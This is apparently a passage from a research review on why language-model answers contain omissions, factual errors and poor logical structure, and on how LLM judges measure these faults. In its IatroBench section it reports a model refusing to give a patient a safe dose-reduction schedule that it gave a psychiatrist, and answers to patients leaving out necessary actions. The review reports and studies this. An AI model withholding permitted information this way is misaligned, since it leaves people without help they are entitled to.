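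To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the second thing appears, typically about 100 words. The model had to continue the text in one task and answer a question placed at the end in the other. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions. In two of them, worded differently, the model had to name the club given the band. In the other two, it had to name the band given the club.

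The model answered each item eight times. If $c_q$ of the answers to item $q$ were correct and $i_q$ were incorrect, its grade was

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A fact counted as stored if the grade was above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tasks, and as known only if the grade was above 0.5 on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues tested recall with and without "thinking" (step-by-step reasoning before the answer). They tested storage only without it, so that a model couldn't get credit for working out a fact it had not stored.

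The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking (26–34% in the paper's results section). Even with thinking, they failed on 11–12%. Smaller models had more gaps in their knowledge. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while failures to recall stored facts became more common.

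Models had stored nearly as many rare facts as common ones but had much more trouble recalling the rare ones. The figures below are for Gemini 3 Pro and compare facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Gain in recall from thinking | 11.3 points | 20.1 points |

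Reversed questions were harder too. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. But when the models chose from a list of options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The models could recognise the link in both directions, even when they couldn't produce the answer.

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. None of the facts needed more than one step of reasoning, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find a stored fact. Thinking also made repeated answers more consistent, which is evidence against the idea that it works by producing more varied guesses.

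The gap between storage and recall is partly due to the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks with help from the article, but it counts as known only if the model passes all four questions. If a model had an independent 93% chance of passing each question, it would pass all four for only 75% of the facts. Real results are not independent, but the standard is still strict. The four questions also include reversed ones, which matter less for omissions. An answer about Oasis needs the name of the club, and on questions in that direction GPT-5 failed to recall about 17% of its stored facts.

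These were all short questions, so applying the results to omissions in long answers is an inference. Recall could be worse in a long answer, because "Tell me about Oasis" gives no hint that the first gig matters. It could also be better, because the model's own sentences provide context, much as the article did in the storage test. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, since developers are likely to prioritise it in pre-training. Models have probably stored fewer facts from obscure manuals or local news.

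Repeated wrong answers to a direct question don't prove that a model lacks the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model ranked the correct answer above every incorrect candidate but never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

How often a fact appears in training text seems to affect whether a model includes it. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about details that sources disagree on, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts for 52.4% of the questions and only one for 45.3%. Models were more likely to give both when more documents in a public web collection supported the less common account.

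That pattern could reflect missing knowledge or failed recall, since Pan and colleagues did not test whether the models had stored the omitted account. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points, so the model must have stored at least some of the accounts it had left out. Many of these omissions are harmless, because most people who ask for a birth date want only one.

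### The same facts in short and long answers

A model can answer "When was Einstein born?" correctly and still get the date wrong when describing his life. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, measured how often this happens. They chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half of them popular and half obscure, and used a language model to help write five factual questions about each. They then asked 16 open-weight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters for these 3,000 facts, once in separate questions and once in 600 long questions that each asked for five facts.

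Most models got 30–50% of the facts right, both in long answers and on separate short questions, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. For nearly every model, 73–78% of the facts were either right in both formats or wrong in both, and every model had more facts wrong in both than right in both. Models of this size therefore often miss the same facts in long answers and on short questions, which suggests missing knowledge or failed recall more than a learned habit of answering briefly.

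The other 22–27% of the facts were right in only one format, usually the short answer. In long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that keeping track of several requests makes recall harder. Alternatively, the first question about a topic may tend to be easier. If so, accuracy should fall in the same order when the questions are asked separately.

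After four correct facts in a row, a model was right about the next one 57% of the time, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three errors in a row, accuracy fell to 24%. Earlier answers may affect later ones, but a model that knows a topic well will produce runs of correct answers even if they don't.

The study also switched off components of four small Qwen models one at a time to find which ones each answer depended on. When a model got a fact right in both formats, the two answers relied on more similar components than when it got the fact right in only one. This fits the idea that a long question can fail to trigger the process that retrieves the fact for a short one, but it is only a correlation, based on 240 pairs of answers.

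Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UNCLE*, came closer to the test of asking about each fact directly. They asked a model about each fact five times and counted the fact as known if at least one answer was right. They then asked for it again in a short question and in a long one. The facts were about people, companies, films, astronomical objects and diseases. The ten models were commercial or instruction-tuned, and most had training beyond SFT.

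| Model | Known facts stated correctly in short answers | In long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 89.2% | 81.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89.7% | 78.9% |

All ten models lost between 1 and 11 points in the long format. Missing knowledge can't explain these losses, because the model had already given the right answer at least once. The losses also include errors and expressions of doubt, so the share of known facts that the models left out must be smaller than these losses.

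In both studies, the long questions name every fact the answer should include, as a question would if it asked for the cause of scurvy, its cure and the protein involved. An ordinary question might not mention the protein, even if a complete answer would include it. Neither study tests whether models include facts the question doesn't name, so both may underestimate how much models leave out when answering ordinary questions.

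### Does SFT teach models to be brief?

SFT teaches a model when to stop as well as what to write. An example answer normally ends with a special end token, which the model learns to predict like any other token. If the examples stop after two or three claims, the model learns to give the end token a high probability at that point, even if it could have continued.

The clearest experiment on the length of training answers is by Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*. They made three training sets from 180,000 chat examples, removing answers above a different length limit for each set. They fine-tuned the same base model, GLM-4-9B, on each set and asked the resulting models for articles of 500 to 4,000 words.

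| Longest answer allowed in training | Share of examples kept | Longest output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | About 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | About 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | About 1,800 words |

The second and third sets differ by around 3,400 answers, less than 2% of the examples, but the longest output doubled. The amount of training data can't explain a change that large. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the full chat data, models could write more than 10,000 words. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) reports that one of these models was still unusual two years later in meeting very large length targets.

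This is strong evidence that SFT examples limit the length of a model's output, but the scurvy answer would fit easily within 600 words. For ordinary questions, typical length matters more than maximum length, and SFT changes typical length too. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), Llama 3 8B's answers to school maths problems averaged 289 characters before fine-tuning and 426 after SFT on 1,000 examples, close to the training average of 457. Fine-tuning on short answers makes a model's answers shorter. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's answers to trivia questions fell from an average of 7.1 tokens to 4.7 after one method of such fine-tuning. SFT therefore moves the length of a model's answers toward that of the examples, which can make them longer or shorter.

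A longer answer isn't necessarily more complete. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), ordinary SFT on long reasoning examples produced the longest answers of the methods compared, but with much lower accuracy than the others. The model had copied the length and tone of the examples without matching their quality.

Two studies come closer to measuring detail. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that models trained on short answers lost at least 79% of their head-to-head comparisons. GPT-4 was the judge and might have rated longer answers higher because of their length, so people checked 50 pairs. They found only four in which GPT-4 had chosen a worse answer for being "more detailed". *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. After the early part of training,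 the model's answers became shorter while the judge's ratings kept improving, so length alone did not determine the ratings.

These results suggest that detailed examples lead to better answers, but a judge's preference doesn't measure how many required facts an answer contains. The longest examples in a dataset also tend to answer different kinds of questions from the shortest, so choosing them changes the subjects a model trains on as well as the amount of detail.

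Fine-tuning can also make a model stop partway through an answer. In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between their own knowledge and retrieved documents that might be wrong. Some of the models chose correctly but stopped too early, with answers such as "Fort Dear" and "Consor". Cutting off a name is different from leaving out an explanation, but both make an answer incomplete. To reduce the problem, they added a term to the loss that gives extra weight to the last tokens of an answer and penalises ending it early, and they report that this led to fewer incomplete answers.

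### Can a model leave out facts it is able to recall?

Changing only the prompt shows that a model can leave out content it knows, because the weights stay the same. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five commercial and open-weight assistants on 100 everyday decisions, each with a list of critical points. For example, one question came from someone with an attached garage who wanted to keep a generator out of the rain, and the answer had to warn about carbon monoxide.

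Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed a critical point in 16% of its answers when no user preference was stated, and in 64% when the assistant's notes included that the user "prefers short, simple answers". The median answer shrank from 482 words to 38. Across all the models, prompts that described the user as anxious or wanting short answers raised the rate by 14 percentage points. The increase was only 3 points when Cahyono compared answers of the same length, so most of the extra omissions came from answers being shorter.

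A brief answer can include these points. One 23-word answer from Gemini told the user to keep the generator at a distance. Omissions fell when a model first listed the essential points without seeing the user's preferences, and then wrote a simple answer that had to include them. In one setting, this reduced Gemini's omission rate from 68% to 44%. For four of the five models, it worked better than an instruction not to leave out important information. This suggests that models can recall much of the missing content but fail to select it when answering briefly.

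What a model includes also depends on who seems to be asking. For *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) wrote medical cases in two versions, one from a patient and one from a doctor. In one case, a patient who was running out of a sedative asked how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus refused to give a schedule in all five graded answers, but gave one every time a psychiatrist asked about the same situation. Across the models, the rate of including necessary actions that safety training might discourage was 13.1 percentage points lower in answers to patients than in answers to doctors. There was no significant gap for other actions.

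Comparing answers to two versions of a question can help show whether a model is withholding information or lacks it. The comparison could not show this for Llama 4, which did badly in both versions. The two versions of a case also differ in wording, tone and at least one clinical detail, so the gap is not due to the person's apparent identity alone. Gringras suggests that safety training penalises harmful statements more than harmful omissions, but found no support for the prediction that models with more safety training would have larger gaps. With only five models, the test could easily have missed such a pattern.

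Less technical wording in a question has a smaller effect. In *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five commercial and open-weight models gave answers that were 0.08 to 0.15 points less informative on a five-point scale when a health question seemed to come from someone who knew less about medicine. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers, so a model can leave out content without becoming less accurate.

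Training can reduce what a model states even when the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to express uncertainty in long answers, first with SFT and then with DPO. After training, the model expressed doubt about 40.7% of the facts it didn't know, up from 1.1%. But it correctly stated only 57.6% of the facts it did know in long answers, down from 81.6%. Some of this drop may come from errors rather than unnecessary doubt, and the result does not separate the effects of SFT and DPO.

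The causal evidence that SFT produces omissions is much weaker than the evidence that it produces factual errors. Gekhman and colleagues changed the facts in the training data and measured how many other facts the model got wrong. In the work on omissions, Bai and colleagues changed the training answers but measured length rather than missing content. Cahyono did count missing content, but changed the prompt rather than the training data. When Becker and colleagues filtered unknown facts out of the training answers, the number of supported claims fell by about half, but their method also shortened the examples and added refusals.

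A more direct experiment would fine-tune the same base model on two versions of the same answers, one detailed and one abridged, and then ask each model about every fact it left out. If SFT teaches brevity, the model trained on abridged answers should omit more facts but answer the direct questions as well as the other model. If it does worse on those questions too, training on shorter answers has also made it worse at recalling facts.

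## How is poor logical structure measured, and what might cause it?

Testers measure poor logical structure mainly by asking people or an LLM judge to rate an answer or choose the better of two. These judgments can rank systems, but they rarely show how often answers are poorly structured. There is even less evidence about causes. In one careful experiment with maths problems, SFT on disordered examples damaged the model's reasoning, but there is little direct evidence on whether SFT changes the structure of knowledge-intensive answers.

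### Three faults with one name

An answer has poor logical structure if its points are badly ordered, it contradicts itself, or its conclusions do not follow. Each of these can occur even when every claim looks fine on its own.

| Fault | Example | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Bad order | Bakers put the loaf in the oven for 40 minutes. They mix flour, water, yeast and salt. They leave the dough to rise for an hour. | Every step is right, but the last one comes first. |
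| Self-contradiction | Both sailors who got citrus fruit from James Lind were under twenty. One of them had been at sea for thirty years. | Either claim could be true, but not both. |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Lemons are sour, so they cure scurvy. | Lemons are sour and do cure scurvy, but not because they are sour. |

A bad inference can do harm even when its conclusion is true. Someone who believed the lemon example might try vinegar, which is sour but contains no vitamin C.

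Contradictions overlap with factual errors, since at least one of two contradictory claims must be false. A fact-check will catch the false claim if there is evidence about it. But no source gives the ages of Lind's sailors, so a checker can find a contradiction about their ages only by comparing the two claims. An answer can also pass a perfect fact-check and still contain bad inferences or present its points in a bad order.

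### Ratings on a written scale

The cheapest method is to have an LLM judge score the answer on a written scale. *LongCrafter* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale for "logicality" that includes the instruction "Do not use external knowledge to judge logicality."

| Score | Wording |
|---|---|
| 0 | "Incoherent, self-contradictory, or impossible to follow." |
| 1 | "Major logical contradictions or invalid reasoning." |
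| 2 | "Some valid reasoning, but also noticeable inconsistencies, gaps, or calculation errors." |
| 3 | "Mostly logical, with only minor unclear or weakly justified steps." |
| 4 | "No noticeable logical errors; reasoning is coherent and conclusions follow." |

The instruction is there because a false answer can still be logical. An answer that blames scurvy on cold weather and therefore recommends warm clothes should score well on this scale and poorly on a separate one for factual support.

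Most of the wording for logicality is about contradictions and faulty reasoning. The judge considers order only if the task involves putting things in order, so it is unclear what score a shuffled explanation of scurvy should get. The "coherence" scale in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) is instead about organisation and whether ideas come in a clear sequence. Scores for logicality and coherence may therefore measure different faults.

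Yuan and colleagues had five experts rate 500 examples, and the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the experts' scores (1 would mean identical rankings). This correlation is strong, but it is for logicality, helpfulness, faithfulness and completeness combined. The examples were also fine-tuning data rather than answers from models being tested.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) reports human agreement on logic separately. Three trained raters scored 5,364 answers, from nine models released in 2024 or earlier, on whether the arguments follow from one another. All three gave the same score 87% of the time for logic and 67% of the time for completeness. But Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was only 0.14 for logic, compared with 0.47 for completeness.

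The two results are compatible because nearly all the scores were the top mark. Three raters who each gave the top mark to a random 95% of the answers would all agree about 86% of the time. The raters seldom saw a logical fault, and when one did, the others often did not. The LLM judges also had trouble with logical structure, and their scores matched human scores better on completeness and helpfulness.

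### Comparing two reports

People agree much better when they compare two texts using detailed instructions. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) had three annotators do this with reports of the kind that "deep research" systems write, in which a language model combines many web pages into a long analysis. The annotators compared pairs of reports on eight points, six of which correspond closely to the three faults. Agreement is again measured on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

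| Fault | What the annotators compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bad order | Whether the sections form one line of argument | 0.72 |
| Bad order | Whether the report introduces concepts before using them | 0.76 |
| Bad order | Whether neighbouring passages connect | 0.68 |
| Self-contradiction | Whether definitions, premises and figures stay compatible | 0.42 |
| Conclusion that does not follow | Whether the evidence is relevant and sufficient | 0.78 |
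| Conclusion that does not follow | Whether the link from evidence to conclusion is explicit | 0.73 |

Contradiction has the lowest annotator agreement, although it sounds like the most objective fault. To find a contradiction, an annotator may have to remember a figure from several pages earlier. Contradictions may also be rare, and rarity lowers this kind of agreement score, as it did for Spiliopoulou and colleagues.

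Much of the agreement between annotators depends on their instructions. Agreement on which report was better overall was 0.37 without instructions, 0.67 with general definitions, and 0.71 when Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote specific questions for each pair of reports and pointed to the passages to inspect. Some of the gain from 0.67 to 0.71 may come from annotators following the same hints.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 16 LLM judges. Each judge compared every pair of reports twice, once in each order, and was right only if it picked the annotators' winner both times. A judge choosing at random each time between the two reports and a tie would be right one time in nine. The judges were right 34% to 74% of the time, and some did much better on one set of questions than another. GPT-4.1 was right 71% of the time on questions from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, but 34% of the time on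 questions from Quora. A judge that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task was right 73–75% of the time, only one to three points better than the best ordinary judge on each set.

### Checking the order of steps

GAMUT directly checks the order of steps in the 17% of its questions that involve a process, such as how an object reached its modern form. The typical process has four steps. One check covers the order of the required steps. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* describes a second check, which has less weight and covers the full sequence if some steps are optional.

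The penalty for bad order depends on how the judge classifies it. The answer about bread contains all three steps, so it passes three of the four checks. If the judge marks the order check as missing, the answer scores 75% on this group of checks. If the judge marks the order as contradicting the rubric, the score is $(3-2)/(3+2)$, or 20%.

A model could get every sequence wrong and lose little of its overall score, because only about 500 of the roughly 27,600 checks test order. Those 500 come from 318 processes, 182 of which have optional steps. The accuracy of the order checks is unknown, because the published results combine them with the other checks and compare judges with one another, not with people. The method also doesn't suit explanations, which can often start from either the cause or the symptom.

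### Finding contradictions

*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o, a 2024 model, finds contradictions. The test used 449 documents in which one sentence conflicts with the rest, and 442 consistent ones. The documents averaged about 37 sentences.

| How GPT-4o was used | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged | All documents judged correctly |
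|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 76.3% | 39.9% | 68.0% |
| Majority vote over repeated questions | 78.7% | 29.7% | 74.4% |
| One question, then a review of its own answer | 67.0% | 14.4% | 76.5% |

The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers contain a contradiction. With one question, GPT-4o would flag 76 of those and about 359 of the 900 consistent answers, so only about one in six flags would be correct. With the review step, about one in three flags would be correct.

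Detecting that a document contradicts itself is also easier than finding the contradiction. When GPT-4o correctly flagged a document after one question, it failed to quote the offending sentence 30% of the time. Tan and colleagues joined documents in pairs, giving each new document two offending sentences. Majority voting flagged 88% of these documents but found both sentences in fewer than 5%.

Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. Tan and colleagues cite psychological research showing that readers often miss contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the two statements are far apart. For *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), two experts read 140 examples in which a language model was supposed to have inserted contradictions. They confirmed 84 of the 100 contradictions within one document or between two, but only 17 of the 40 "conditional" ones, where statements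 conflict only under some further condition. Either the experts missed the rest or the model had not created real contradictions.

### Checking whether conclusions follow

Finding a bad inference means checking the links between claims. Zhao and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and the principle connecting them, called a warrant. In the scurvy example, the claim is that lemons cure scurvy and the grounds are that lemons are sour. The unstated warrant would have to be that sour foods cure scurvy, and writing it out makes the mistake obvious.

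In maths, a step-by-step check can find the exact line where the reasoning fails. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, reproduce a solution to a problem that asks how many whole numbers satisfy a condition. The solution finds that the number must be above 1,000, then that it must be between 1 and 100. It notes that these requirements conflict, drops the first without a good reason, and answers 100. (The correct answer is 901.)

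Prose has no such fixed standard, because how much evidence is enough depends on the question and the reader. A judge may also fill in a missing step of the argument itself. Zhao and colleagues planted defects in reports and tested whether judges preferred the damaged versions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, preferred them unusually often when the defect was a missing warrant or a broken connection between neighbouring passages. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models fill the gaps as they read. They compared judges with human annotators only on the overall choice of report, so the comparison doesn't show how accurately a judge spots bad inferences.

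### How often do recent models fail?

The best figures for recent systems concern contradictions. In *TVIR*, Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to six commercial deep research systems and three versions of their own, TVIR-Agent, each with a different underlying model. Each report received a consistency score out of 100, based on how many contradictions GPT-5.2 found within it. The other two columns show how well the cited pages support the report's facts and how well the report is written, including its organisation, clarity and style.

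| System | Consistency | Support from citations | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.6 | 92.4 | 45.6 | 72.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking DeepSearch | 89.2 | 17.7 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 88.5 | 15.0 | 66.9 |
| Genspark Deep Research | 84.6 | 35.3 | 69.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with search | 84.0 | 47.5 | 69.4 |
| TVIR-Agent with Qwen3-Max | 83.0 | 53.7 | 69.3 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 80.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
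| TVIR-Agent with GLM-4.7 | 80.2 | 68.6 | 69.2 |
| TVIR-Agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 76.2 | 51.2 | 69.9 |

The consistency score depends on how many contradictions each report had, so a score of 84 doesn't mean that 84% of the reports had none. No system avoided contradictions entirely. Consistency is different from factual support, since Grok and Gemini came second and third on consistency but had the two lowest scores for citations.

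The systems' writing scores differ by only about five points. As with the coherence scores in *LLMEval*, the systems may be similar, or the judge may be unable to tell them apart. Human annotators agreed with the automatic scores on 70% of comparisons, but that figure is for the average of five text measures, so it doesn't validate either column.

There are no comparable figures for bad inferences. Zhao and colleagues report how often each of 16 models beats the others, not how often each one fails. They also read many of the losing reports and found three recurring problems: plausible claims that can't all be true, smooth transitions between ideas that have no real connection, and causal claims that give no mechanism. Models with step-by-step reasoning switched on did not consistently write more logical reports.

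*Deep Research*, a survey of deep research systems (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), reports that as of November 2025 most tests of logic used symbolic puzzles, short passages or artificial deductions. These tests did not measure whether a model could sustain an argument over many pages, reconcile sources that disagree, or avoid leaps and circular justifications. ReportLogic has since measured some of this, but it covers only reports and only compares them. Nobody yet knows what share of ordinary paragraph-length answers contain a bad inference.

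### Does the training loss ignore order?

People often suspect that SFT fails to teach structure because its loss adds up penalties for single tokens, with no term for the order of the whole answer. Suppose the second point in a training example about scurvy is about collagen, but the model would have put the cure there. The penalty falls mainly on the token where the collagen claim begins, because the rest of the claim may be easy to predict from the example's preceding words.

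But order still affects the loss, because the penalties add up to the negative log-probability of the whole answer, $-\log P(a \mid q)$, and a shuffled answer is a different sequence with a different probability. Training on well-ordered examples therefore makes well-ordered answers more likely, even though the loss has no separate term for order.

A model that writes one token at a time may still be able to plan. An answer that begins "Scurvy harms the gums in two ways" must go on to describe two ways. Information about what comes later helps a model predict that opening, and the loss allows the weights to learn it. The same loss can also teach the overall form of a long output. For example, Zhao and colleagues used SFT to train their judge to write complete evaluations that cover all eight points in a fixed format.

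A more plausible weakness is that SFT always has the model continue from the example's words, so it gets no practice at recovering from a bad start of its own. That could explain some disorganised answers, but the experiments here don't test this hypothesis.

### What happens when the examples are disordered?

To test the effect of structure, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which already had instruction training, on 4,618 correct maths solutions from a reasoning model. Each solution had a long section of reasoning, with false starts and corrections, followed by a clean final explanation. They then made altered versions of the training set. Some changed the content but kept the structure, while others deleted, shuffled or replaced steps in the reasoning and kept the final explanation unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on four maths tests.

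| Training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 54.2% |
| Unaltered solutions | 66.3% |
| **Content altered** | |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 2.7% |
| **Structure altered** | |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
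| All steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

(Li and colleagues give the starting model's average as 56.7%, but its scores on the four tests average 54.2%.)

Training on examples with wrong answers gave the model most of the benefit of training on correct ones, while shuffling all the steps removed nearly all of that benefit. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the examples matters and that the content of each step matters very little. The claim about content is too strong, because the model could hardly solve anything when every digit was random, and shuffling a third of the steps did about as much damage as randomising 70% of the digits. Some differences are also small in absolute terms. On one of the four tests, which has only 30 problems, the gap between training on correct and on wrong answers was three problems.

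The models' solutions are better evidence about coherence than their accuracy is. Over 92% of responses from models trained on shuffled steps began with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. These responses also referred to calculations that appeared nowhere. A model trained on steps from other solutions would announce a "Case 2" without a "Case 1". SFT had taught these models to reproduce the disorder in their examples. This contradicts the strong version of the suspicion about the loss, that it is insensitive to order, because such a loss could not have had this effect.

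None of these tasks was a knowledge question. Order matters a lot in a maths solution because later steps use earlier results, but it matters less in an explanation and not at all in a list of cheeses. Content probably also matters more for knowledge questions. A model can still learn to add from an example with a wrong digit, but if an example gives a false date for a treaty, the model learns that date. Even so, badly organised example answers may also teach a model to write badly organised answers to knowledge questions.

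### Other possible causes

Length is one possible cause of contradictions, and Ma and colleagues suggest it explains why several strong systems scored poorly on consistency. An answer with 10 claims has 45 pairs of claims that could conflict, while one with 100 claims has 4,950. Most of the direct evidence comes from studies of fiction. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that consistency errors grow linearly with a story's length, much more slowly than the number of pairs. *ConWriter* (2026) found that some models make fewer errors relative to length in stories four times as long. Longer texts therefore tend to contain more contradictions, but not necessarily more per page.

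How a system assembles a report may matter as much as the model's training. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 84.0 on consistency as a commercial product with search, but 76.2 inside TVIR-Agent. Both systems use the same model, so its training can't explain the gap. TVIR-Agent writes one section at a time, and for each new section the model receives only the titles, summaries and subheadings of the earlier ones. A figure in section five could easily conflict with one in section two that is no longer in the model's input. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two systems also differ in other ways.

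Uncertain knowledge could cause contradictions as well as factual errors. Suppose a model gives one date for an event 60% of the time and another date 40% of the time. If it mentioned the date twice and chose independently each time, it would contradict itself 48% of the time. In practice the first mention influences the second, so the real rate should be lower.

### Does ordinary SFT make answers less coherent?

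The closest direct evidence again comes from Li and colleagues, who also fine-tuned the model on short worked solutions instead of long ones. Its average accuracy fell from 54.2% to 43.8%, so fairly ordinary SFT data made it worse at reasoning. This shows that SFT can do harm, but accuracy on maths problems doesn't measure coherence. The model had also already had instruction training, so the experiment can't show what SFT does to a base model.

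Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned two base models on 2,000 examples that an LLM judge had rated highly for logicality. Both models answered more questions about long documents correctly than the same models trained on rival datasets. But the examples also had the highest ratings for helpfulness, faithfulness and completeness, so the improvement could have come from any of these qualities. The tests scored only whether the answers were correct, so it is unclear whether the models' answers became more logical.

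## Can evaluators tell the three failures apart?

Evaluators can tell the three failures apart if they check for each one separately. A single LLM judge that scores several qualities is less reliable. It often overlooks missing or badly ordered content, and one serious factual error can lower its scores for qualities unrelated to facts. People separate the qualities better, at least when the flaws are obvious. All the LLM judges below have had training beyond SFT.

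### What the scores should do

If an answer makes ten true claims that match a list of reference facts one for one, its factual precision and factual recall are both 100%, whatever order the claims are in. Order needs its own measure, such as the share of the 45 pairs of claims that appear in the right order.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% (10 of 10) | 100% (10 of 10) | 100% (45 of 45) |
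| Four claims deleted | 100% (6 of 6) | 60% (6 of 10) | 100% (15 of 15) |
| Four claims falsified | 60% (6 of 10) | 60% (6 of 10) | 100% (45 of 45) |
| All claims shuffled | 100% (10 of 10) | 100% (10 of 10) | About 50% |

Deleting claims lowers only recall. Falsifying them lowers both precision and recall, because each false claim replaces a true one. Shuffling affects only the measure of order.

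The pattern changes if the answer already contains mistakes. If two of its ten claims are false, precision starts at 80%. Deleting the two false claims raises precision to 100% without changing recall, while deleting two true claims lowers precision to 75%. The effect of a false claim also depends on whether it replaces a true one. Adding a false eleventh claim to the original answer lowers precision to 91% but leaves recall at 100%.

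### What a judge's scores do instead

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this kind. The researchers took 1,000 good texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of data) and damaged each one in 18 ways, with every type of damage meant to harm one quality. GPT-3.5 scored the original and damaged versions from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. The table shows how far some of the scores fell.

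| Damage | Informativeness | Coherence | Freedom from contradiction | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence deleted | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Sentences reordered | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Facts changed to conflict with the source | 2.52 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.78 |

A missing sentence or a bad order barely changed the scores GPT-3.5 gave, even on the scales meant to catch these faults, but conflicting facts lowered every score. The lower informativeness score is reasonable, since the false claims replaced true ones. The lower grammar score is spillover, meaning a fault in one quality lowered the score for another.

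The kinds of damage were not equally severe. In the published example, the version with conflicting facts changes all three sentences of a summary, while the incomplete version drops only one. The table therefore can't show how much more sensitive GPT-3.5 is to false content than to missing content.

GPT-4 detected the intended damage more often than GPT-3.5, but the damage also spilled over more into its scores for other qualities. Telling the judge to consider only the stated quality produced small, unstable improvements. Even when Hu and colleagues left the quality out of the prompt, contradictions and bad grammar lowered the scores. This suggests the scores partly reflect a general impression of the text, whatever quality the prompt names.

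Later studies describe similar problems. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "criteria entanglement bias" for judges' tendency to give similar scores on every scale even when some qualities are clearly weaker. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt.

In an extreme case, reversing the criterion left most verdicts unchanged. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct decide whether replies to health questions met a written criterion. They then reversed the criterion's meaning and left the replies unchanged, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 17% of the verdicts changed for one model's replies and 32% for another's. In a separate test, they kept the criterion and had Qwen judge pairs of replies, one written to meet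 it and one written to violate it. The verdicts differed as they should in 38% of cases.

Another small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired replies, so some of these failures may come from faulty test material. Bagaria and colleagues say that limited model capacity is not the problem, but they tested only one judge, with 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might do much better.

### Why omissions are harder to notice

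The best recent evidence on omissions comes from medical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took corrected notes of consultations and made flawed copies by removing, adding or altering one fact. They then tested whether an LLM judge, given the consultation transcript, scored the flawed copy lower than the corrected note. Guessing would do this half the time. Eight judge designs did so for 79–94% of the notes with an added or altered fact, but for only 50–63% of those with a missing fact.

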